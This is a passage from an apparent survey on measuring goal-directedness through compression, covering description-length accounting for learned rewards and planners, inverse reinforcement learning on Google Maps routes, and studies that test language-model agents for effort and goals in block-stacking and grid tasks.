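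Suppose the observer trains a large network on those 100 moves and uses it as the planner. The network can memorise them all, so there is nothing left to correct, and the goal-based code saves 100 bits if the network's weights aren't counted. But Bob needs the weights to decode the moves, and they now contain the 100 coin tosses. When the weights are counted, the gain is zero at best.

The same thing happens with real networks. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, note that image classifiers can reach 100 per cent accuracy on training pictures with random labels. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is a complete code length only if the sender and receiver agreed on the trained network in advance, so using it alone would make this look like perfect compression. When they used a training method that counts the weights in the code length,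 the code for random labels on pictures of handwritten digits ended up as long as with uniform guessing, and the weights contained no information. With the true labels, the code was shorter than with uniform guessing, and the weights took up about half of it.

How much an observer must charge for therefore depends on how the observed behaviour can reach the planner:

- An exact planner has no access to it. Nor does a forward-backward model, if its training data leave out the system under test.
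- In Zeng and colleagues' single-loop method, the policy learns from the current reward, and the behaviour reaches it through the reward network. But the final policy also depends on all the earlier rewards it trained on. To make the count complete, the observer can charge for the final reward and train a new policy on it from scratch, with a procedure that Bob can repeat.
- A policy that practises from the expert's states, or a Q-network fitted to the expert's moves, learns from the behaviour directly. The observer has to charge for the planner too.

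One check that takes little computation is to fix the planner and then record more moves. The network that memorised 100 coin tosses has no advantage on the next 100. If it gives each prediction a probability of 0.9 and is right half the time, the new tosses take 174 bits to encode instead of 100. But new moves don't reveal all memorising. If a robot follows a fixed lookup table of random moves, it repeats them whenever it returns to the same cells, and a network that has memorised the table will predict them well. To distinguish that robot from one with a goal, the observer needs to see it move in new cells or a new maze.

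### What each method's output omits

MacDermott and colleagues' search does not count the bits needed to describe the reward, so it gives a lower bound on the highest MEG score but not on the compression gain. In CliffWorld, the best reward found for the optimal policy scored 34.3 nats, or 49 bits per episode. Writing down a reward for each of the 40 cells at 8 bits per cell takes 320 bits, so the reward saves nothing overall until the seventh episode. A lookup table with one of four moves for each cell takes only 80 bits and predicts a deterministic policy perfectly. The code that uses the learned reward is therefore always longer than the table, however many episodes the observer records. Naming the goal square takes only 5.3 bits, so a code with a short reward could still be shorter than the table, provided that the coding scheme already includes the cliff and the step penalty.

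The discriminator trained by adversarial methods does not output a code length. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* discusses an earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning, whose discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action once training succeeds. It does so whether the observed system was heading for an exit or choosing moves by coin toss, because in both cases the trained policy has become indistinguishable from the system. To get a code length, the observer has to look up the probability that a planner assigns to each recorded move.

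Fu and colleagues' own discriminator contains a reward g and a value-like term h, but the training may not divide them correctly. Kang explains that, in a deterministic environment, successful training determines only their combination f, which equals the logarithm of the probability with which the system takes each action. Separating the reward from the rest requires four conditions:

1. The true reward and g depend only on the state.
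2. Each action has a certain outcome. The wind in CliffWorld already violates this.
3. The possible moves link the states together closely enough.
4. Training reaches its exact optimum.

An ordinary maze can fail the third condition. Suppose every action takes the robot to a neighbouring cell, and the cells are coloured like a chessboard. We can add 1 to the reward of every black cell and subtract γ from the reward of every white one. Every path alternates between the colours, so the discounted changes add up to 1 starting from a black cell and 0 starting from a white one, whichever route the robot takes. The best moves therefore stay the same, and the method can return either reward.

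The two rewards lead to different behavior if the robot has a fifth action, "stay". Suppose the exit is white, its original reward is 1, and γ is 0.99. A robot that wants to reach the exit will go there and stay. Under the altered reward, staying at the exit earns 0.01 per move and staying on a black cell earns 1, so the observer would predict that the robot stops on a black cell. Fu and colleagues note that letting an agent stay where it is in every state is one way to satisfy the condition.

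Before the change, both rewards predict the same moves and need the same corrections. An observer who doesn't count the reward's length will therefore get the right score even with the wrong reward. Counting the length helps here because "reach the exit" is shorter than "reach the exit, and prefer black cells to white".

*IQ-Learn* has a related weakness. Adding the same number to the Q-values of all four actions in a cell doesn't change the predicted moves, but it changes the reward that the observer calculates from those Q-values. Zhang and colleagues repeat Zeng and colleagues' objection that this reward is inaccurate. The code length calculated from Q is then not the code length for the reward, which the observer would have to plan again to find.

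The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *IQ-Learn* reports a correlation of 0.99 between the recovered and true rewards for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, after ten demonstrations. On a small grid, its method recovered rewards very similar to those from the classical maximum entropy method, more than three times as fast. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, IQ-Learn's correlation averaged only 0.53. The Hopper figure compares total rewards over whole episodes, which can hide errors in individual states. If the recovered reward includes an unwanted term γh(s′) − h(s), the γh(s′) from each step nearly cancels the −h(s) from the next, so the total changes very little.

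In a forward-backward model, the vector z may be too short to distinguish all the rewards. Ten numbers at 8 bits each allow 2⁸⁰ different vectors, but the 10 by 10 maze has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of goal cells, so on average about a million sets share each vector. The model makes the same prediction for all of them, although some require different moves. This planning error usually lowers the score. The observer also can't tell from z which of the million sets the robot is pursuing.

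The classifier in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* can underestimate or overestimate the gain, which is calculated from its probability c as log₂ [c / (1 − c)] bits. For a policy with a true gain of 40 bits, c would have to be about 1 − 10⁻¹², and 10,000 training policies are too few to calibrate a probability that close to 1. If the classifier returned 0.9999 instead, the estimated gain would be only 13 bits. A policy with no gain could also get 0.9999 if it differed from the training policies in some irrelevant way. Xu and Rivera foresee that scores may cluster near 0 and 1, and they suggest multiplying the ratios from two easier comparisons, sparse rewards against dense ones and dense rewards against random policies.

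They also use sparsity in place of the length of the reward's description, which isn't always a good substitute. "Keep away from the walls" is a short rule, but it gives a reward in many cells. A sparse reward can have a long description if the few rewarded cells are scattered at random.

### Coding a network through its training

To restore the lower bound for a learned reward or planner, the observer has to count the bits needed to describe the network. Writing out the weights is valid but very wasteful. Prequential coding avoids sending them. Alice and Bob agree on the untrained network, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice encodes the first few moves with the untrained network, and Bob decodes them. Both then train their copies on those moves, use the updated copies to encode and decode the next few, and repeat. At the end, Bob has all the moves and the trained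 network.

Orseau and colleagues' device mixture already works like this, but it uses counts instead of a network. If a system makes the same move four times in one context, encoding those moves takes 5.1 bits in total, compared with 8 under uniform guessing. The early moves take more bits than the later ones because the code is still learning, so the total accounts for what it learns.

Blier and Ollivier compared several codes for the labels of two sets of pictures, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes). The lengths are in thousands of bits:

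| Code | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights after network compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code, which sends imprecise weights | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

An observer who wrote out the networks' weights would conclude that the weights take more bits than they save. With the prequential code, the same kind of network saves 98 per cent of the bits on MNIST and 73 per cent on CIFAR10.

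In a goal-based code, Alice and Bob would have to infer the reward and plan again after each stage. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out that retraining from scratch for every new example is impractical, and uses blocks of examples instead. If each block is as long as everything before it, a thousand moves need about ten rounds. Chen and colleagues' loop-free method took 0.43 hours on the small maze, so ten rounds would take about four hours.

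The resulting score is a proper lower bound for goal-based codes that use the same learning procedure. The observer can also code the moves with a network that imitates them directly, without a reward or planner. If the goal-based code is shorter, then the assumption of a goal helped predict the moves. The comparison is fair because both code lengths include the bits needed for learning.

Sometimes the observer wants only the length of the network, for instance to judge whether a learned reward is simple. A common estimate is the regret, which is the prequential length minus the length of the same data under the final network. If 1,000 moves take 600 bits in the sequential code and 350 with the final network, the regret is 250 bits. Yang and colleagues prove that when the final network fits its data almost perfectly, the average regret is at least the description length of the trained weights,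 in a code based on how often training would produce each set of weights. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret also had correlations above 0.9 with the difference between training and test performance.

Finzi and colleagues regard the subtraction as a heuristic. Both lengths are upper bounds on the ideal ones, so their difference needn't be an upper bound on anything. The subtraction also doesn't give Bob a message from which he could decode the network. The lack of such a message is compatible with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because the code in the theorem depends on a distribution over trained networks that an observer generally can't calculate. The whole prequential length is safer to use for a lower bound on the compression gain.

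*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an explicit code for the network itself. Alice and Bob each hold a copy of a student network, and only Alice needs the teacher network. The student generates a list of possible training examples using random numbers that Bob can reproduce. Alice uses the teacher to choose an example and sends Bob its position in the list, and both copies of the student train on it. The closer the student is to the teacher, the fewer bits Alice needs to send her choice.

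Suppose the teacher goes left with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.6. Sending a particular move drawn from the teacher takes 0.80 bits on average in the student's ordinary code. Bob can use any typical move of the teacher's, so he needs only about 0.33 bits. Each message also has an overhead of a few bits, so in practice one message covers a large batch of examples.

The length of this code doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. For language models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, the length was about 1 bit per weight, compared with about 4 bits for the best methods that round the weights. Qiu and colleagues estimate that calculating the length takes 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues found this calculation 2 to 10 times slower than the prequential estimate, which usually gives a length several times larger.

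The method applies to networks that generate their own examples. A policy does this, but a reward network does so only with a planner attached, so coding a reward this way would require planning at every step of the student's training. In goal attribution, the method is more immediately useful for shortening the goal-free description. Orseau and colleagues contrasted the goal of winning at go with a long list of weights, but that list may be much longer than a mechanical description needs to be. A shorter goal-free code reduces the compression gain, so an observer who uses an inefficient goal-free code will credit the goal with savings that have nothing to do with it.

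### Exact plans for small cases

In a small environment, the observer can measure the errors directly. The observer can plan exactly for the reward that an approximate method found, which shows the planning error, and for every reward on a short list, which shows whether the search missed a better one on that list. *IQ-Learn* does a check of this kind on a small grid, though it compares rewards instead of code lengths.

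Fu and colleagues also tested their method on random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, and recovered the true reward when they restricted g to states. But random environments may be unusually easy. In an environment with uncertain outcomes, Kang's conditions fail only if the states can be assigned values, not all equal, such that in each state the expected value of the next state is the same for all four actions. This gives 48 equations in 16 unknowns, which almost never have such a solution when the transition probabilities are random. The chessboard maze has a solution because its moves are so regular. Tests on small cases should therefore include environments with structure like that of the large ones the observer cares about.

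A small test also can't show how the errors grow. In the maze with doors, the observer could track this by adding doors one at a time. Exact planning is still feasible with 20 doors, at 0.4 seconds per sweep. If a learned planner's error rises steadily from 0 to 20 doors, the observer has some idea of what to expect at 40, although the planner could still fail suddenly between 20 and 40.

### New environments

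An observer can test the reward without counting weights by moving the system to a new environment. The observer first fixes the reward and the planning procedure, then changes a wall and records the new moves. Bob could have had both the reward and the procedure before the new moves were made, so only the corrections to the predicted moves count. A lookup table from the old maze will fail wherever the changed wall alters the best route, while "reach the exit" still applies.

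The observer's choice of environment matters. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrations in one MDP are consistent with a family of rewards, and a reward from that family is reliable only in environments where demonstrations would leave a sufficiently similar family. The paper's algorithms therefore select new dynamics that help to identify the reward from few demonstrations. In the chessboard maze, adding "stay" would immediately distinguish the two rewards, whereas moving a wall would not.

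A learned reward that works well in the original environment may still fail in a changed one. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, some learned rewards only encouraged an agent to copy the expert's old actions and failed when the environment changed. Zeng and colleagues found that policies trained in a new environment did better with rewards recovered by their method than with rewards from the methods they compared it to.

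A failed test is harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists the assumptions under which experiments in designed environments can identify a goal in principle. The agent must see everything, act optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. If such an agent goes the wrong way after a wall moves, it may have a different goal, or it may be bad at finding new routes.

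The agent may also have a wrong model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats this model as only partly revealed by behaviour. It examines which actions the agent might take after a change, given the observer's uncertainty about the model, rather than looking for one reward. If every model consistent with the observed behaviour leads to the same action, the observer can predict that action without knowing which model is correct.

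MEG scores also depend on which parts of the environment a policy visits. MacDermott and colleagues note that two policies can have very different scores even if they differ only in what they do in the starting state. A robot that turns left at the start may spend the run in a part of the maze where its goal predicts every move, while one that turns right never gets there. Testing both from the same set of starting cells would remove this difference.

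### An experiment on the lower bound

Researchers have mostly judged these methods by how much reward a policy earns or how closely two rewards correlate. Neither is measured in bits, so the results don't show how often an approximate score exceeds the exact one. Researchers could measure how often this happens in an experiment on mazes with 0 to 20 doors.

The experimenters would build robots that pursue a known goal, robots that follow a random lookup table, and robots that pursue a goal but have a few deliberate blind spots. Each approximate method would receive the same recorded moves and report a score. The experimenters would then compute exact plans for the reward that the method found and for every goal on a fixed list, and count the bits for everything Bob needs. At 200 sweeps per plan, planning for 100 goals in the maze with 20 doors would take a little over two hours.

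Subtracting these scores would give each of the three errors separately, with the search error measured against the list. The robots with random tables matter most, because any large gain over a lookup table would be false. The experimenters should run each learned planner twice, once with the robot's moves in its training data and once without. If the false gains appear only when the moves are included, and vanish when the score counts the bits needed to describe the weights, observers could in practice treat a score that counts all the bits as a lower bound. If the false gains remain when the moves are left out, something other than memorising is raising the scores, and a high score in a larger maze would need other evidence to support it.

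## What has been done in large environments

The maze with 20 doors has about 100 million states. The Google Maps road network has about twice as many, and researchers have inferred rewards from the routes people take through it. Their results suggest that an observer can search for rewards in a very large environment if each plan takes little enough computation. Researchers who test language models for goals have mostly given up that search. Some fix the goal in advance and measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue it, while others also look inside the model for signs of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of these methods measures an objective property of the system.

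### Rewards from millions of trips

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) treats each road segment as a state and each permitted move to the next segment as an action. The researchers split two weeks of recorded trips by date into 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation. They removed unusually long trips and those with loops or poor GPS signals. The average car trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments.

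Each recorded trip ends at the driver's destination, so the observer already knows the driver's goal in the everyday sense. The researchers inferred how much drivers dislike each stretch of road on the way, given its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and type. They expressed this dislike as a reward that is never positive.

The same reward works for every destination. A lookup table would need a separate entry for each pair of position and destination, which is 4 × 10¹⁶ entries for 200 million segments, while the largest reward in the study has 360 million parameters. This is the same contrast as between the maze's lookup table and "reach the exit", but in a real environment.

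Each destination still needs its own plan. The network has roughly 360 million links between segments, so one sweep of value iteration takes about 0.4 seconds at a billion operations a second. One sweep for each of the 110 million routes would take more than a year, and a trip of 100 segments needs about 100 sweeps. The researchers reduced this work in three ways.

*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) divides the world into regions and trains a separate reward for each one in parallel. A region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because it has to contain all the reasonable routes between the start and end of a trip.

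They also compressed the map. They merged each segment that had only one way out with the next segment, because the driver has no choice to make there. They split junctions with many exits into several with fewer, which reduced the padding needed to store the map. In a test region, these changes reduced the number of segments from 124,402 to 84,944 and made training 2.7 times as fast. The share of routes predicted exactly stayed at about 45 per cent.

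The third change was to the planner.

### Ten random steps and a shortest path

Maximum entropy IRL, the standard method, gives each route a probability proportional to exp(total reward). It is slow, because long routes need many sweeps.

It can also fail completely. Suppose every junction has three exits and every move has reward r. There are 3ⁿ paths of n moves, and each has a weight of exp(r × n), so together they have a weight of

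(3 × exp(r))ⁿ

If r is above −ln 3 (about −1.1), this total grows with n. Long, aimless paths then outweigh the short ones, and the predicted driver never arrives. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. In training, they saw large jumps in the loss when the learned rewards came close to zero.

Their own method, receding horizon inverse planning, combines soft value iteration with a search for the single best route. For each recorded trip it does the following:

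1. Find the best total reward from every segment to the destination with Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast shortest-path search.
2. Starting from these values, run ten rounds of soft value iteration.
3. Simulate a driver who chooses randomly, with the resulting probabilities, for ten moves and then follows the best route.
4. Compare the roads this driver uses with the recorded route, and adjust the reward.

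With no limit on the number of random moves, the method is the same as maximum entropy IRL, and with zero random moves the simulated driver always takes the best route. Ten moves gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing many nearby options and considering the rest of the trip only roughly. If so, the shortcut models drivers better than the full calculation does.

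The evidence for better routes is much weaker than the evidence for faster training. In nine test cities, the new method predicted 50.30 per cent of car routes exactly, compared with 50.07 per cent for maximum entropy IRL. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

### Exact matches and code length

The final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It predicted 49.6 per cent of car routes exactly, while Google's existing formula, which combines travel time with hand-tuned penalties, predicted 42.8 per cent. This is a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For two-wheelers such as scooters, which the data cover in fewer places, the gain was 24.1 per cent.

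For a compression score, the probabilities matter more than the matches. Barnes and colleagues report both for car trips in the nine test cities. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood, which their formulas imply is in nats per route:

| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Loss | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 3.93 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 3.59 | 46.3% |
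| One number per link | 360 million | 26.7 | 49.3% |
| Network plus one number per link | 360 million | 2.88 | 50.3% |

The reward with one number per link matched more routes than the network did, but its loss was seven times as high. An exact match depends only on which route has the highest reward, while the loss also depends on how much probability the planner gave to the driver's route when its first choice was wrong. If the matched routes had added nothing to the loss, the others would have averaged about 53 nats each, which corresponds to a probability of around 10⁻²³. A compression test needs the loss, which is missing when researchers report only exact matches. Here the test would favor the network by 33 bits per route, before counting any parameters.

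Adding the network to the link numbers gives the lowest loss, 1.02 bits per route below the network alone. If this held worldwide, it would save 112 million bits over the 110 million training routes. Writing out all 360 million link numbers at 8 bits each takes 2.9 billion bits, so the larger reward would make the whole description longer. But Barnes and colleagues penalised non-zero link numbers during training, and Alice could send only the non-zero ones. Each would take about 36 bits, 28 to identify the link and 8 for the number. The larger reward would then shorten the description if fewer than about 3 million links, or 0.9 per cent, had a non-zero number. The network's 144,000 parameters shorten the description, since they take 1.2 million bits and save 54 million compared with the weighted sum.

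Some of the link numbers correct errors in the map rather than measure what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is almost never closed. Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour, but many took the gated road anyway. The learned reward compensates with a large positive number on that link. Interpreting that number as a preference would wrongly suggest that drivers like passing the gate. As with the mouse's desires and beliefs, the same moves fit a different reward when the observer has the wrong map.

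The study doesn't compare these losses with a goal-free code, so it doesn't measure a compression gain. A rough calculation shows why the comparison matters. Suppose a trip passes 30 junctions with three exits each. Guessing uniformly takes 47.5 bits. Naming one of 200 million destinations takes 27.6 bits and the network's corrections take 5.2, so the goal-based code takes 32.8 bits and saves 14.7. With one number per link, the corrections take 38.6 bits, which makes the goal-based code longer than guessing. But if the rule "stay on the bigger road" predicts 90 per cent of the choices, a goal-free code using it needs only about 17 bits, plus a few to mark the end of the trip, and is shorter than either goal-based code. The Google study assumes that drivers have destinations, but an observer could still show that they do, for instance by using a code that gives nearby or frequently visited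 places shorter names.

### What makes roads easy

A road network is much more convenient than most large environments. Its map is available in advance, and each turn leads where the map shows. Most junctions have only a few exits, and distant cities hardly affect each other's routes, so the researchers could plan for each region separately. Since no road has a positive reward, driving in circles never increases the total reward, and a shortest-path search quickly finds the best route.

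The state is also just the driver's position, and nothing like the maze's doors multiplies the number of states. Barnes and colleagues say their planner works in any MDP that suits maximum entropy IRL, as long as an observer can compute the starting values efficiently. The maze with 60 doors could fail to meet this condition.

Learning to rank the five or so routes that Google Maps already suggests for each trip would have made the problem much easier. The researchers rejected this approach because the driver's actual route is often not among them.

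The recordings come from people who were using the app for directions, a weakness that more computation wouldn't fix. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour, note that a platform selected these routes, so they need not reflect the population's preferences. A driver who follows the app's directions mostly reveals the app's reward. A flexible reward can also fit all six of the possible reasons the review lists for a detour around a toll road: price, a school deadline, having no access to a vehicle, poor information, a gap in the GPS data and congestion.

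Tran and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026. None of the transport studies they summarize is larger than Google's, though they don't claim to have found everything. In one of the smaller studies, from 2023, Zhao and Liang learned a reward from taxi trips in Shanghai and used it to predict routes to destinations they had left out of the training data. There is less evidence that a learned reward still works in another city, or after a real change such as a new toll.

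### Rewards for text

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. As in road networks, each action has only one possible outcome. But with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁴⁸ possible texts of 100 tokens, which is too many for any shortest-path search to cover.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid planning by adapting IQ-Learn, the method that learns a Q-function in place of a reward. They train a model to minimise

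−ln π(token) + λ × [ V(text) + ln π(token) − γ V(text with token) ]²

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. The expression in brackets is the reward that the model's probabilities and values imply, so the second term keeps the implied rewards small. The researchers tested models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on tasks such as summarising news and solving school mathematics problems. The IRL methods matched or outperformed ordinary training and produced more varied answers.

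This makes IRL practical with far more states than the road network has. But an observer looking for a goal no longer gets a short reward function, because the implied reward depends on the chosen token and computing it requires a whole language model.

Other studies try to recover the reward that developers used in training. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) reports reward models that approximate the original objectives of language models trained on human feedback, but finds that a model's behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward. *Learning from Failures* (2025) calls this a central limitation. Its method concentrates on examples where the current reward is wrong or ambiguous, which rules out some alternative rewards.

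The shortest of these rewards would have the best description-length score, and language models may help to find that reward. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write candidate rewards as computer programs. An evolutionary search keeps the programs that fit the expert's behaviour, and the language model writes variations on them. The researchers tested the method on simulated robots, gridworlds with written instructions and tasks in Android apps, and report accurate rewards that produced strong policies.

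Programs suit compression because an observer can count their length directly. The language model's billions of weights don't add to that length, since Alice uses the model only to find the program and Bob can run the program without it. The search can still miss a better reward, but it considers short reward programs from the start, whereas gradient methods usually return a large network.

### Measuring effort towards a given goal

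The alternative is to choose one goal and not search at all. A simple version checks how well a system achieves the goal, but failure may only mean that the system lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual reward − random reward) / (reward with full use of abilities − random reward)

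A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

Their tasks involve stacking blocks. In one task, the model is given three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres tall, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height. Averaging nine measurements reduces the error to a third of that. In a separate test, the researchers ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

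With three blocks, choosing at random gives an average tower of 15 centimetres, and perfect knowledge gives 16.25. If the simulated builder averages 16.1 and the model 15.8, the model's score is 0.8 / 1.1, or 0.73.

In a second task, the model is told the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. This is NP-complete in general but easy with five blocks. In a third task, the model must build these towers, with a 20 per cent chance that each action goes wrong and a 20 per cent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combines measuring, choosing and building.

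In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since overtaken by newer models. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, and measuring was the main weakness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated text saying that it should probably take more measurements, but it measured each block only once. GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed building instructions almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

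The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the score seems to measure a fairly general tendency. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but performance stayed well below what the model's abilities allowed. Long prompts didn't explain the shortfall.

The method takes little computation because the researchers run 10,000 simulations for one goal in a small world, but it can't discover a goal that nobody has listed. Everitt and colleagues point out that they test only the goal in the prompt, and that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early might be fully pursuing the goal of finishing quickly. The score can't distinguish this from a lack of effort, but a search over rewards could.

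The score also measures reward earned, not bits saved, but an observer could obtain a code length from the same simulations. If the simulated builder chooses blocks A and C in 70 per cent of the runs, describing a model's choice of those blocks takes about 0.5 bits of corrections. The simulation would be the planner, with the model's measured weaknesses built in, and the observer could use it to test several goals. The description would have to include the bits needed to encode those measurements.

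### Reading a model's map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moves towards a marked goal in grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect the model's performance.

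When the grid contained a key but no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games. An observer who tested only for the goal stated in the prompt would have recorded these moves as random errors.

To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each cell from the model's internal activations. The better type of probe identified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. It was usually off by less than two cells when locating the model or the goal, but was much worse at finding walls. The researchers then computed the best moves on this decoded map. Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right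 on the decoded one. These moves may have been sensible given an inaccurate representation of the grid.

Inferring beliefs this way could take much less work, since one probe reading would replace a search through trillions of possible beliefs, like the search in the dark maze.

The decoded map doesn't yet predict the model's moves better than the real map does. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of the moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9 per cent on the real one. Some of the 57.9 per cent would also fit by chance, because two of the four moves often lead towards the goal when there are few walls. Accuracy rose when the researchers allowed up to ten possible positions each for the model and the goal, but so did the number of moves that counted as correct. In a goal-based code, choosing one of ten positions for each would take 6.6 bits, while stating the move directly takes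 2.

The researchers used another probe to look for the model's plan. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe predicted the next action correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five actions correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. The model's activations therefore contain some information about later moves. But when the researchers altered the activations to move the goal, the model's choices changed only if every layer was altered at once, so it is hard to tell which of the decoded information the model uses.

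The observer needs access to the model's activations, many labelled examples for training the probes, and a known goal. The method has also been tried only where the model can see the whole grid. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, walked into dead ends they had already discovered. The researchers left partly hidden grids for later work, although knowing a model's beliefs would help most there.

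Both studies deal with complicated agents in tiny environments. The largest grid has 225 cells, and computing an exact plan for it takes almost no time. The studies are evidence that knowing the right plan isn't enough to interpret a language model's mistakes, but they don't test whether planning for rewards fails in large environments.

### Two mice and many drivers

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the formal approach fails when agents influence each other. They imagine two mice that can smell the same cheese and watch each other's choices. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other must decide whether it is bluffing or bad at following a scent. That depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think, and so on. For methods that look for a stable pair of strategies, the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If each mouse makes ten moves and can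 respond to everything the other has done, it has 4³⁴⁹⁵²⁵ possible strategies. The new polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games doesn't help, because it requires players who see everything.

An observer can often avoid this problem by treating the other agents as part of the environment. If recordings show how the second mouse behaves, planning for the first is an ordinary single-agent problem. Similarly, Google's researchers represented other traffic only through predicted travel times, even though drivers slow each other down, and still matched half of the trips exactly.

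This simplification assumes that the first mouse knows how the second behaves. If the first mouse were mistaken, an observer would have to infer that belief too. The simplification also fails when many agents change their behaviour together. Tran and colleagues point out that if a new toll sends thousands of drivers onto other roads, travel times change too, and an observer has to recalculate everyone's routes.

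Rajcic and Søgaard also deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. On Dennett's view, two goal attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that is looking for something yellow may in fact be looking for cheese, and nothing in its head would show the difference.

To support their doubts about probes, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the probes in the grid study, which located the goal by reading a model's activations as it ran rather than its weights. The goal was marked in the prompt, though, so those probes show that the model keeps track of the goal cell but don't show that it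 wants to reach it.

The claim about objectivity is harder to answer, but the scores are still informative. As with the balloons, observers who use the same rewards, planner and goal-free code get the same score. The network described trips in nine cities with 33 fewer bits than the link numbers did. That difference is a fact about those trips and those two rewards, and it would matter to anyone who wanted to predict the next trip. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can have practical value if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. But they reject the inference that the reward that predicts best among those tried is the system's goal.

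Some researchers prefer to study agents in realistic simulations and watch how their behaviour develops, without attributing goals. This avoids the search over rewards, but it gives up the predictions a short reward could make about situations nobody has simulated. They acknowledge that a simulation's value depends on how closely it resembles real use, and that real use keeps changing.

### An experiment on a street map

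Researchers could test these positions in an environment that is large but easy to plan in. They could train a language-model agent to make deliveries on the map of a real city, and train some copies to prefer routes past a particular building. Separate teams would study the copies without knowing which ones had this preference. One team would search for short rewards and plan on the map, another would measure effort towards the stated goal of delivering parcels, and a third would use probes. The researchers would then close some roads, and each team would predict the new routes.

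The effort score would probably show that some copies deliver more slowly than they could, but not why. If the search finds the building and predicts the new detours, it provides something the other methods lack, but it isn't worth the computation if a network trained directly on the old routes predicts the detours equally well.

The same experiment could also help test whether goal attributions are objective. Several teams could search independently, each with its own language for writing rewards. If their best rewards predict the same detours, the choice of language matters little in practice, even if the rewards look different. If the rewards fit the old routes equally well but predict different detours, Rajcic and Søgaard's objection matters in practice, because the score alone gives no reason to trust one prediction over another.

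The experimenters could then remove the road network's simplifying features one at a time, by making turns unreliable, adding gates that open and close, or letting delivery agents compete for the same parcels. The first change that makes the reward search predict worse than direct imitation would show which feature the Google result depends on most.
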